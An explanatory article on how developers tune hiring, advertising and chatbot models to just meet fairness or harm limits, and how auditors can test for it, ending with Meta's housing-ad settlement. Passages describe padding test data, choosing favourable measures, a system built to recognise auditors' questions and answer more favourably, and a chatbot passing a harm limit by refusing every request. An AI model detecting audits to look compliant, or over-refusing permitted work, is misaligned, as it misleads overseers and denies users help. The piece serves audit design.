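# Tuning AI models to just meet harm and fairness limits: how it happens and how to test for it

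## What a tolerance limit is and why tuned models stop at it

A tolerance limit is the largest measured harm or group disparity that a rule allows in a system. Regulators, courts and companies apply such limits to software that helps decide who gets a job interview or a loan, and to chatbots that might give dangerous answers. The software is usually a model, a program that has learned from past cases how to handle new ones. A developer who knows the limit in advance can keep adjusting the model before the test until it is just good enough to pass. This tuning may reduce a real disparity, but it also changes what an outsider can conclude from a pass.

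Most limits on group disparity are based on the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for 800 places, and a model selects 500 from A and 300 from B, giving selection rates of 50% and 30%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, here 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. The parity gap is the difference between the two rates, here 20 percentage points. Equal treatment by these measures means a ratio of 1 and a gap of 0, so a tolerance limit is either a minimum ratio or a maximum gap.

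### The four-fifths rule

The best-known limit of this kind is the US four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice screens out one group disproportionately. The rule took its present form in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies published that August. Employers were using written tests that kept many minority applicants out of jobs, often with no evidence that the scores related to the work. By the end of 1976, the agencies had two different sets of guidelines on the subject.

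The agencies called the four-fifths figure a "rule of thumb" and said it was not a legal definition of discrimination. They wanted it to keep their attention on serious discrepancies in hiring and promotion, and they warned against applying it automatically. An employer who recruits widely may fail the test unfairly because it draws an unusually large pool of applicants from one group. Another employer may pass because its reputation for discrimination discourages members of a group from applying.

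The figure mattered to employers because they had to validate a procedure only if it had an adverse impact. Validation means showing that results on the procedure relate to job performance, and it was technically complex and costly. Raghavan and Kim describe this incentive in a law review article, *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. Courts have generally declined to treat the ratio as the test of discrimination. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called the EEOC's reading of the law unconstitutional, and the EEOC has moved to rescind its part of the Guidelines, as the National Law Review reports.

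Computer scientists have also taken up the ratio, turning a guide for enforcement staff into a number that a program can optimise. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace this use to a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, which defined a data set as having "disparate impact" when the ratio is 0.8 or less. What federal agencies would generally regard as evidence of disparate impact became its definition, the rule was extended from employment decisions to any yes-or-no decision, and the comparison with the most selected group became a comparison with the majority group. Popular fairness toolkits then adopted the metric.

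### Why the best permitted model lies on the limit

An ordinary training algorithm looks for the model that makes the most accurate predictions on the data. To enforce the four-fifths rule, Raghavan and Kim explain, a developer changes the instruction: find the most accurate model among those whose impact ratio does not fall below four-fifths. This is constrained optimisation. With a limit *L* on the gap, it reads

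$$\min_{f}\ \text{error}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{gap}(f)\le L$$

where *f* stands for any model the developer could build. A floor under the ratio has the same form, because requiring B's rate to be at least 0.8 of A's is the same as requiring 0.8 times A's rate, minus B's rate, to be no more than zero.

A constraint binds when it changes the best available solution. The new solution then lies exactly on the limit, because any model with a gap below *L* could be made more accurate without exceeding *L*. The developer could use the unconstrained model, the most accurate one available without the limit, for a small random share of applicants. Average error would fall because the unconstrained model makes fewer errors, and the gap would rise slightly but stay under *L*.

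To raise the ratio with only 800 places, the developer has to select one fewer person from A for each extra person from B. At first, the last person admitted from A and the first person turned away from B have almost the same predicted value, since otherwise the model would have chosen differently. The first swap therefore loses very little predicted value. Each later swap loses more, because the candidates given up from A get stronger and those added from B get weaker, as judged by the model's own predictions. Suppose the first swap lowers the total predicted value by one point, the second by two, and so on.

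| Swaps | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Parity gap (points) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 300 | 0.600 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 50 | 450 | 350 | 0.778 | 10.0 | 1,275 |
| 55 | 445 | 355 | 0.798 | 9.0 | 1,540 |
| 56 | 444 | 356 | 0.802 | 8.8 | 1,596 |
| 100 | 400 | 400 | 1.000 | 0.0 | 5,050 |

The optimiser stops after 56 swaps, at 444 and 356. With one fewer swap, the model would fail the rule. A 57th swap would lose another 57 points and bring no benefit under the rule. Full equality would take 44 more swaps and lose another 3,454 points, more than twice the loss so far.

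Economists call this marginal loss the shadow price of the constraint. It is the amount by which the best achievable result would improve if the rule-maker loosened the limit slightly. Here it is 56 points, the amount lost on the last swap. (Tightening the limit by one more swap would lose the developer another 57. The two figures differ because only whole people can be swapped, and *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) notes that problems without smooth curves need not have a single shadow price.) *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) works out the shadow price for a standard type of classifier under a fairness tolerance. It concludes that tightening the tolerance when the price is high adds a great deal to the developer's loss, while loosening it when the price is low saves the developer little. The price also roughly indicates how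 tempted the developer is to find another way past the test, since it is what the developer would save per swap by doing so.

A hard limit on disparity and a penalty for it are nearly interchangeable in practice. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that a developer can replace the limit with a penalty and try different penalties until the resulting model solves the original problem. A developer working this way has no reason to choose a heavier penalty than is needed to meet the limit.

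A limit does not bind if the unconstrained model already meets it. If that model had selected 430 from A and 370 from B, its ratio would be 0.86, and a floor of 0.8 would change nothing. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) formalizes when a limit binds. The required adjustment is zero if a classifier with the lowest possible error already satisfies the tolerance, and greater than zero if the disparity exceeds the tolerance. The shadow price of a limit that does not bind is also zero, so the developer has no motive to tune. Even when a limit rules out the developer's first model, the developer can sometimes meet it with almost no loss of accuracy. Raghavan and Kim cite research in which models of similar overall accuracy differed considerably in their disparities, and they credit parity tests with pushing firms to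 look for those with smaller disparities.

All of this assumes that the developer cares only about predicted value and meeting the rule. A firm that wants equal outcomes for their own sake will go above 0.8, and a cautious firm may aim for 0.85 in case the auditor's sample gives a lower figure than its own.

Limits on harm work the same way. A company might require that a chatbot give dangerous answers to no more than 1% of a set of test questions. The developer can lower the rate by making the chatbot refuse more often, but each extra refusal risks losing a useful answer. If extra refusals do make the chatbot less useful, a developer who considers only usefulness and the rule will stop adding them when the rate of dangerous answers falls to about 1%.

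### How vendors reach the limit in practice

Hiring vendors seldom run the optimisation in this pure form. Many of the published techniques use each applicant's race or sex as an input. Raghavan and Kim report that this has limited their use in employment, because developers worry that the law may treat using such inputs as discrimination in itself. A second family of techniques uses demographic data only to choose the model, not to score applicants, but it is not yet widely used.

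Firms often use a simpler method. They build a model and test whether selection rates differ across groups. If they find a significant difference, they remove the inputs that contribute to it, rebuild the model and test again, repeating this until the model passes. In the example with 800 places, the ratio might rise from 0.60 to 0.71 when the vendor drops applicants' postcodes, to 0.77 when it drops gaps in employment, and to 0.82 when it drops the name of the university. The vendor then stops because the model has passed. How far the final ratio exceeds the limit depends on the effect of the last removal, so this method should produce ratios a little above 0.8, less tightly clustered at the limit than an optimiser's. The vendor also doesn't know whether removing a different set of inputs would have reduced accuracy less or closed more of the gap.

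Firms describe the routine as a good-faith attempt to avoid discrimination. Raghavan and Kim suggest that firms also want to avoid litigation. A plaintiff in a US disparate-impact case must first show statistically that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. This may be difficult or impossible if the vendor has already built the model to pass the test it expects a court to use. Both motives can produce the same model, so an auditor cannot tell from the test results alone which one the firm had.

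Industrial psychologists ran the same tests on hiring assessments long before machine learning, but they weighed the result against the assessment's validity and other job-related factors. Raghavan and Kim object that automatically enforcing a ratio replaces this judgement with a mechanical rule. A developer who did not think to write a preference into the objective, for instance that the model should not rely heavily on where a candidate studied, has little control over whether the resulting model is consistent with it.

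### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The regularity here is the link between the impact ratio and whatever a regulator cares about but does not measure. A ratio above 0.8 is some evidence that the hiring process as a whole treats the groups alike when employers have never heard of the limit, but it is mostly evidence of tuning when they have tuned for 0.8. The law therefore predicts that regulators will learn less and less from a pass about the unmeasured parts of the process as more developers aim at the number. A higher ratio can still reflect a real change in who gets hired.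 In the 800-place example, 56 people from group B get places that they would otherwise have missed.

Some employers did something similar before machine learning was involved. In 1978, the EEOC and its partner agencies wrote that some employers had recently removed the overall adverse impact of their procedures and hired enough minority workers or women to meet the four-fifths figure. They noted that such an employer might still require a minimum score on a written test that was unrelated to the job and had an adverse impact on minorities, and compensate by hiring a large enough share of the minority applicants who reached that score. The overall ratio would then be acceptable, even though the irrelevant test still excluded people. The agencies decided that they would generally not spend enforcement resources on such employers, since so many others had worse overall results, but a rejected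 individual could still bring a complaint.

A modern counterpart is the choice of a cutoff score. Raghavan and Kim describe how a firm might pick a cutoff at which two groups pass at similar rates even though the underlying ranking strongly favours one of them. If recruiters then consider candidates in rank order, the disparity returns at the next stage.

Goodhart's law is a generalisation from experience, not a theorem, and how strongly it applies depends largely on whether the easiest way to improve the number also reduces the harm. In the worked example, actually reducing the harm loses 1,596 points, while changing the test data may lose almost none.

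### Open aiming, flattering measurement and deception

When a developer openly tunes a model to just meet the limit, the developer changes the model itself and hides nothing. Real applicants will experience the 444 and 356 selections, and an auditor who knew every detail would find the reported ratio correct. Anyone who objects to the outcome is objecting to the limit, which may be too lax or may apply to the wrong quantity.

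Flattering measurement improves the test result without changing the model. Suppose the original model, with its selection rates of 50% and 30%, selects everyone above a fixed score. The vendor adds 167 well-qualified people from group B to the test data, all of whom score high enough to be selected. The measured rate for B rises to 467 out of 1,167, or 40%, and the ratio rises to 0.80, but no actual applicant is better off. Raghavan and Kim describe this method and others. If the test looks for a statistically significant difference, a firm can use a smaller data set, which is less likely to reveal one. If software searches a platform for candidates who have not formally applied, the firm can choose which people count as the pool.

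A vendor may do any of these things without meaning to mislead. Before a model goes into use, the developer has to guess who will apply, and a wrong guess can happen to favour the vendor. For example, a model that shows parity among applicants in New York may not show it in Atlanta. Raghavan and Kim concede that it is difficult to know whether a firm chose its data in good faith. Intent may matter when a regulator sets penalties, but the measurement is equally misleading either way.

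Flattering measurement becomes deception only when the vendor makes a false statement or supplies false evidence. A vendor deceives the auditor by saying that the padded data resemble the real applicants when it knows they don't. It is also deception to submit a different model from the one in use, or to program a system to recognise the auditor's questions and answer them more favourably, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test.

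A stricter limit works only against developers who aim for it openly. Raising the floor from 0.8 to 0.9 in the 800-place example would take 79 swaps instead of 56, and honest compliance would lose 3,160 points instead of 1,596. A developer who aims openly would then give group B another 23 places, but one willing to pad the test data or deceive the auditor would have about twice as much reason to do so.

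## Choosing a measure that is hard to satisfy without reducing harm

Most developers would prefer an easier way to pass the four-fifths rule than the 56 swaps in the 800-place example. Whether they find one depends largely on what the rule measures, so a rule-maker should choose the measure before setting the limit.

### Passing a parity test without helping anyone

A selection rate doesn't measure how well each applicant would have done the job. As Raghavan and Kim point out, a model that selects people at random therefore passes any parity test, although it predicts nothing. A vendor could even match the selection rates of two groups by ranking applicants in group A carefully and picking from group B at random. The best candidates in B would then have no better chance than the worst.

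Recall the firm that picks a convenient cutoff score. Suppose its model scores 1,000 people from each group as follows.

| Cutoff | A at or above it | B at or above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 300 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 70 | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |

With the cutoff at 70, the firm can report perfect parity. But if its recruiters work down the ranking and stop after 120 people, they will call 100 from A and 20 from B. Raghavan and Kim want firms to report a model's performance at the cutoff they intend to use, and to use measures designed for rankings if recruiters will work from a ranking. A vendor selling to many employers, however, may not know how each of them uses the scores.

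Whether a process passes also depends on how selective it is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The selective employer has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule, while the other has a ratio of 0.81 and passes. Yet per 1,000 Black applicants, the selective employer hires 5 fewer than it would at the white rate, and the other hires 170 fewer. Under a 5-point limit on the parity gap, the selective employer would pass and the other would fail.

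Developers can exploit either version. Under a minimum ratio, a firm can loosen its first screen until nearly everyone passes, which pushes the ratio towards 1, and then reject people at a later stage that nobody tests. Under a maximum gap of 5 percentage points, a model that selects fewer than 5% of every group always passes, whomever it excludes. A rule-maker can prevent both by requiring both limits at the selection rate the employer expects to use.

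Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, describe a model that met a fairness limit without anyone trying to make it pass. They had a language model predict from census records who was employed. With the same records and threshold, switching to software that stores numbers in 8 bits raised the share of people selected from 45% to 54%. The parity gap between the sexes fell from 5.67 to 4.17 points, within the 5-point tolerance. When they compared the two versions at the same number of selections, the 8-bit version failed too. Such reversals were rare, and in every case the gap was so close to the limit that sampling error could have changed the verdict.

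### Fairness hacking

Fairness hacking means searching among fairness measures or protected attributes for a combination that makes a model look fair. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) named it after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. A company usually wants a disparity that is not significant, while someone attacking the company may want a significant one, and both can search for the result they want.

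One way to game a fairness test is to keep the same measure but choose which attributes to test. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm that was right 75% of the time, with no bias built into the data. By chance, some attributes still showed a large difference between people with and without them, while others showed none. Someone accusing the algorithm of bias and someone defending it could each find an attribute that supported their case.

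They then trained a model on a US medical survey to predict how much health care people use, and compared groups on 134 yes-or-no attributes. The usual protection against chance findings is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted false-alarm rate, here 5%, by the number of tests. This widens the interval around each estimate. For race, the differences in percentage points were:

| Measure | Difference | Interval for a single test | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
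|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity (share of true positives found) | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Statistical parity (selection rate) | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

After the correction, the intervals for equal opportunity and error rate include zero, so those differences no longer count as significant. Meding and Hagendorff recommend the correction, and it prevents false accusations. But a firm that wants to hide a racial disparity can add 133 attributes that no one asked it to test and then correct for them. On the same data, correcting for only three attributes would give an error-rate interval of about −10.9 to −1.9, which still excludes zero, although the equal-opportunity difference would still lose its significance. The rule-maker therefore needs to specify a short list of attributes as well as the correction.

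The other form is to keep the attribute and vary the measure. Meding and Hagendorff applied 12 fairness measures to the medical model. For race, four showed a bias against white people and eight showed a bias against Black people. For widowhood, two showed a bias against widowed people and the other ten showed a bias against everyone else. In a further simulation, the algorithm's accuracy differed by 70 percentage points between two groups, yet three measures, including statistical parity, showed no bias.

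Correcting for the number of tests does not solve this, because the conflicts between measures reflect real differences and would remain even with unlimited data. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool for assessing whether defendants awaiting trial are likely to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

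Both statements can be true. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of people with a low score do. If half of a group of 1,000 reoffends, 750 of its members must have high scores, and 300 of those will not reoffend, which is 60% of the group's 500 non-reoffenders. If 30% of another group of 1,000 reoffends, only 250 have high scores, and the 100 of them who do not reoffend are 14% of its 700 non-reoffenders. A given score means the same thing in both groups, but non-reoffenders in the first group are about four times as likely to get a high one. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of hacking, but a developer who can choose the measure after seeing the results will often find one that makes the model look good.

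They recommend choosing the measure beforehand, based on a stated view of what fairness requires in that setting, and defending the choice. They are doubtful about reporting every measure because the results will contradict each other, though they grant that doing so can reveal hidden moral assumptions. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes an index of how far the measures diverge on one model. An auditor could use it to see how much the choice of measure mattered, but it would not help them choose one.

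### Multiverse analysis

Even if the regulator fixes both the attribute and the measure, a developer can still choose which people to test and how to group them. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, expose these choices using multiverse analysis, a method from psychology. The analyst lists the decisions behind a result and the plausible options for each, repeats the calculation for every combination, and reports the whole spread of results.

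They trained models to predict which low-income Americans under 65 have public health insurance. Varying nine design decisions, such as the type of model and the handling of age, gave 61,440 models. For each model they calculated the equalized odds difference between racial groups. This is the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in the share of insured people the model correctly identifies and the other in the share of uninsured people it wrongly marks as insured. A score of 0 is perfectly fair by this measure and 1 is as unfair as possible.

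They then evaluated every model in 28 ways without changing the model. The analyst could compare white people with everyone else or compare all racial groups separately, keep or drop certain small groups, and use the full test data or one of six subsets, such as residents of San Francisco. This gave 1,720,320 scores. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.80%, the scores ranged from 0 to 1.

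Much of the spread came from the choice of grouping. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 on the full data when every group was compared separately. Across all the subsets, its scores ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 with separate groups and from 0.02 to 0.48 with the minority groups merged into one. A developer could have merged the minority groups, reported the 0.02 and presented the model as almost perfectly fair.

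The headline figures probably overstate how much an honest analyst could change the result. When all groups are compared separately, the reported figure is the largest gap between any two of them. The two smallest groups made up only 0.33% of the data, so a few people could move a group's rate to 0 or 1. Simson and colleagues also included practices they advise against, such as dropping small groups, because they had seen them in published work. A regulator who allowed only defensible options would get a narrower range of results, though the effect of merging groups suggests it would still be wide.

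Simson and colleagues' approach is compatible with Meding and Hagendorff's preference for a few well-justified measures. They keep the measure fixed and vary the rest of the evaluation, so all the scores measure the same quantity and an auditor can meaningfully compare them. For a finished model this takes little computation, 28 calculations in their case. Exploring the design decisions as well takes much more, but a random 1% of the combinations identified the most important decisions almost as well as the full set.

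A developer can use a multiverse analysis for hacking by running it privately and publishing only the best score. Simson and colleagues warn against this and want the full results published. The auditor should also draw up the list of options, since a developer could add ones that make the model look good or leave out ones that make it look bad.

### Scoring harmful content by its worst version

Harm measures have a similar weakness. Regulators in the UK and the EU increasingly accept numerical scores as evidence that online platforms protect their users. A platform might run a detector that rates each recommended item from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) and publish the average. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study how a platform could lower that average without reducing the harm users see, by switching between equivalent versions of the same content. It could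 swap a caption or thumbnail, or recommend a hateful post in a paraphrased form that the detector rates as mild.

To fix this, Burnat and Davidson group equivalent items into classes and give every item the highest score in its class. One class contains four sentences, taken from a public test set for hate-speech detectors, that express hatred of women with different verbs. If the detector's highest score for the four is 0.92, all four count as 0.92, and the platform gains nothing by switching one for another. Burnat and Davidson call this score the semantic envelope and prove that it is the smallest possible correction if equivalent items must have equal scores and no item's score may fall.

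In the worked example, a platform wants as much engagement as possible while keeping its average score at or below 0.20. The most engaging harmful item scores 0.95 in its original form and 0.15 in a disguised form. When the auditor scores items individually, the platform recommends the disguised item every time and passes with an average of 0.15, even though everything users see is harmful. The repaired score gives the disguised item the highest score in its class, 0.95. The platform's best response is then to mix it with a harmless item that scores 0.14 until the average reaches exactly 0.20, which leaves 7.4% of exposure harmful and reduces engagement by about 18%. Using each class's average score instead of its highest would leave 14.6% of exposure harmful.

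The repaired score also gives a guarantee. Take the highest score in each harmful class, and let *α* be the lowest of these, here 0.85. Every harmful recommendation then adds at least 0.85 to the total from which the platform computes its average, so

$$\text{harmful share of exposure}\;\le\;\frac{\text{published score}}{\alpha}=\frac{0.20}{0.85}\approx 0.235$$

whatever the platform does. The guarantee is only as good as the detector. If the detector rates every version of some harmful class at 0.05 or less, the ceiling becomes 0.20/0.05, or 400%, which tells the regulator nothing. Burnat and Davidson would report such a class separately as uncertified until someone improves the detector.

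Labelling errors weaken the guarantee further, because the auditor has to add the largest possible error to the ceiling. If *α* is 0.90 and each item has up to an 18% chance of being mislabelled, the ceiling rises from 22% to 40%. The error bound has to hold for each item separately because, even if annotators agree often on average, a platform could recommend only the items they disagreed about. Checking a class of 20 versions with three annotators takes about an hour of work in total.

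All of the evidence is synthetic. In 500 randomly generated catalogues, the harmful share averaged 100% under item-by-item scoring and 11.6% under the repaired score, but Burnat and Davidson built the catalogues so that disguised versions would fool the detector. The results therefore show that the loophole can be very large, but not how large it is on any real platform. The method also does not address new disguises outside the published classes, lobbying over which items count as equivalent, or harm that moves to another platform.

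An auditor could adapt the idea to the chatbot with the 1% limit on dangerous answers. The auditor would group rewordings of the same question into a class, and the chatbot would fail the question if any wording drew a dangerous answer. Adding wordings can raise the failure rate but can't lower it, so the rule would have to set the number of wordings as well as the limit.

A chatbot can also meet a harm limit by refusing every request, much as a random model meets a parity limit. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) addresses the fairness version of this problem with a protocol, designed first for Iraq, that tests whether language models treat social groups alike. The protocol shows the share of requests answered beside each comparison, so a model that refuses everyone equally cannot appear fair.

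### Combining parity with true outcomes

Raghavan and Kim would keep parity tests and add three measures that compare predictions with outcomes. Predictive validity is the overall accuracy of the predictions. Differential validity is the difference in that accuracy between groups. Subgroup calibration measures whether people with the same score go on to do equally well, regardless of group.

The random model passes a parity test but has no predictive validity. A test of differential validity would show that the scores of the vendor who draws names from group B by lot predict performance much better for A than for B. If members of B who score 70 perform as well as members of A who score 80, a calibration check shows that the scores underrate B. These three checks may not detect the convenient cutoff at 70, because a ranking that favours A can be accurate and well calibrated. To detect it,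 the auditor still has to compare selection rates at the point in the ranking where recruiters stop.

Tests that rely on outcomes can mislead when the outcome data are themselves unfair. Suppose a firm that used to discriminate trains a model on its past hiring decisions, in which it rejected many good applicants from group B. A model that learns to reject such applicants will look accurate and calibrated for both groups, because the auditor is comparing it with the same biased decisions. Raghavan and Kim respond that a parity test uses no outcome labels, so biased labels cannot distort it, and it would detect the low selection rate for B. They also suggest checking whether the best predictive model for one group differs sharply from the best model for another, which can be a sign of biased labels. Researchers are still working out how to do this for complex models.

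Outcome measures are also mostly limited to testing before deployment, because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. A developer can test a model on past data with known outcomes, though future applicants may differ. Once the model is in use, an auditor has data on the real applicants but lacks many of their outcomes. The auditor can still run a parity test. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) predicts that courts will keep using selection rates, since they appear in rules from the four-fifths rule to New York City's 2021 law on hiring software.

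Developers can also satisfy outcome measures in ways that defeat their purpose. One such measure requires the people selected from each group to succeed at the same rate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that the most profitable way to comply is sometimes to select the least promising members of one group. If even the best candidates in group A succeed only 60% of the time, while candidates in group B succeed 75% of the time on average, a firm can equalise the rates by passing over group B's strongest candidates.

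*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) provides a second example. It tests a common technique that sets a different threshold for each group to equalise their error rates. On census data, the technique lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Tomar classes this as levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off worse off while nobody gains. Requiring a minimum accuracy for each group would catch most levelling down. Of the cases where the technique narrowed a gap by race or sex, only 1.7% stayed within one point of the original model's accuracy.

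### Fixing the measures in advance

Auditors may be unable to tell from the results alone whether they were reported selectively. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) tested whether auditors could detect selective reporting in explanations of a model's decisions. Ordinary variation between runs was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking, so the paper recommends removing hidden choices beforehand. Selective reporting of fairness scores is probably also hard to detect, because the scores vary so much for a single model. Auditors could follow the example of Alseelawi and Aljumaily, who published their hypotheses, measures and exclusion rules before running any model.

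A rule-maker or auditor could proceed as follows. (A developer might still select a model that looks fair on one lucky sample, which calls for control over the test data.)

1. Describe the harm in words, choose one main measure for it, and write down why. Define what counts as one case, for example whether an advertising audit counts impressions or people reached.
2. Work out how a developer could meet the limit uselessly, such as by selecting at random, refusing every request or making the model worse for everyone. Add a second measure, with its own limit, that would expose each of these.
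3. List the attributes, groups, exclusions, cutoffs and statistical corrections. Zhang and Chu would add the survey weights and the numerical settings of the software.
4. State the smallest disparity the test can detect. With 50 matched pairs of requests, Alseelawi and Aljumaily expect about 15 pairs in which a model answers one request and refuses the other, and they could detect only a split of about 84 to 16 among those. A finding of "no difference" means little without such a figure.
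5. List the defensible alternatives to the main evaluation, run them all, and publish the range. Decide beforehand whether failing under an alternative means failing the audit or having to explain the result.
6. Choose a baseline for each published rate. Tomar found that the threshold technique harmed some combination of race and sex in 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or sex alone. Among models accurate enough for an auditor to accept, the figure was 61.7%, and merely rerunning an ordinary model with a different random seed gave 55.0%.
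7. Have someone else review the plan, then deposit a dated copy with a third party before anyone scores the model, and log every later change with a reason. The review is worth its cost: when Alseelawi and Aljumaily checked their first 25 groups of test items, 24 failed at least one item on their own checklist.

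## Meta's housing advertising settlement as a worked case

In June 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled a lawsuit with the US Justice Department over housing ads. They agreed on the measure, the groups and the limits before Meta reported any results, much as the steps above recommend. In all five reports it published up to October 2024, an outside reviewer confirmed that Meta had complied. But the terms allowed Meta to comply without helping anyone find housing, and independent tests suggest that the way Meta complied made ads reach fewer people for the same money.

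The U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta over how its algorithms choose who sees housing ads. A landlord decides who may see an ad, such as adults in one city, and the algorithms then pick which of those people see it by predicting who will find it relevant. The department alleged that these predictions relied partly on users' sex and race and skewed the ads' audiences. The lawsuit was its first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, according to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054 (the legal maximum at the time) and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to correct the skew.

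### Measuring the skew

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines an ad's eligible audience as all users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. An impression is one display of an ad. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience received in those 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the housing ad itself. The variance, which has nothing to do with the statistical term, is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios:

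$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|\,\text{eligible ratio}_g-\text{delivery ratio}_g\,\right|$$

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 0.4 of the ad's impressions and women 0.6. The variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so moving 10% of all impressions from women to men would remove the skew. The formula halves the sum because each moved impression changes both groups' shares.

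Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It does not record their race, so it estimates race from surname and zip code using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It then sorts people into four groups: African American, Hispanic, White and other.

In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) argue that the eligible audience is a reasonable baseline because the ranking algorithms do not affect it and Meta already restricts how housing advertisers can target people. Ads also stay fairly relevant, since the advertiser's preferences shape the audience. But variance does not reveal skewed targeting. If a landlord advertises only in mostly white suburbs, the ad can reach a mostly white audience and still have a variance near zero.

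Variance can also be low when an ad severely under-reaches a small group. If African American users have an eligible ratio of 0.05 and never see the ad, the variance may be only 5%, although their impact ratio is zero.

### The coverage targets

The settlement required Meta to keep a certain share of its housing ads, called the coverage, within a variance of 10%, and a smaller share within 5%. It did not cap the variance of each ad. The parties set lower targets for April and August 2023 and final targets for that December, according to their joint letter to the court (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023). The table compares the final targets with the results for May to August 2024 in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report by Guidehouse, the outside reviewer.

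| Variance | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The settlement required Meta to meet the department every month while it built the system, report its test results and work towards proposing targets. Both sides therefore had evidence of what the system could do before they agreed on figures as precise as 56.8%. The targets probably reflect what Meta expected to achieve more than a separate judgement of how much skew is acceptable. The parties were also under pressure to agree, because without targets the settlement would have become void at the end of 2022 (the court later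 allowed a few extra days).

### How the system adjusts bids

When an ad space opens in someone's feed, Meta runs an auction among the ads that could fill it. As Timmaraju and colleagues describe it, each ad's total bid is the value of the impression to the advertiser plus a figure for the quality of the user's experience. The Variance Reduction System applies a multiplier to the advertiser value. Suppose a housing ad has an advertiser value of 10 and a quality figure of 2, and a rival ad has a total bid of 13. The housing ad would lose with a total of 12, but a multiplier of 1.2 would raise its total to 14, and it would win.

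A program trained on past auctions by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good choices, decides when to adjust a bid. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the user and, for each group, whether the ad has so far been shown to that group too often or too rarely. It either raises the bid or leaves it alone, though Meta can also have it lower bids. The program does not receive the user's sex or race, so the method can work only if the summary carries some indirect information about them.

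In training, the program earns a point for each new impression that goes to an under-served group and loses a point for each one that goes to an over-served group. (Meta adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.) If women are under-served and the next 100 impressions go to 60 women and 40 men, the reward is 20. The reward doesn't depend on the 5% and 10% thresholds, so the program, unlike the optimiser that stopped after 56 swaps, is still rewarded for narrowing a gap after it meets the limit. This may help explain why Meta beat its targets by 3.4 to 8.0 percentage points. Meta could still tune the system to the targets in other ways, such as by changing the size of the multipliers.

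The reward also doesn't depend on how many people see the ad or what it costs. If the ad went to 40 women and 20 men, the reward would again be 20, despite 40 fewer impressions.

Timmaraju and colleagues report that the system significantly improved the measure in live tests, and that Meta then applied it to housing ads for all US users. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presents the system as a step towards more equitable delivery and cites the reviewer's verification as support.

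### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid for its work, with the Justice Department's consent. The settlement excluded firms that had already worked for either side on the matter. It also let the reviewer request any information it considered necessary, and a court could settle disputes over access.

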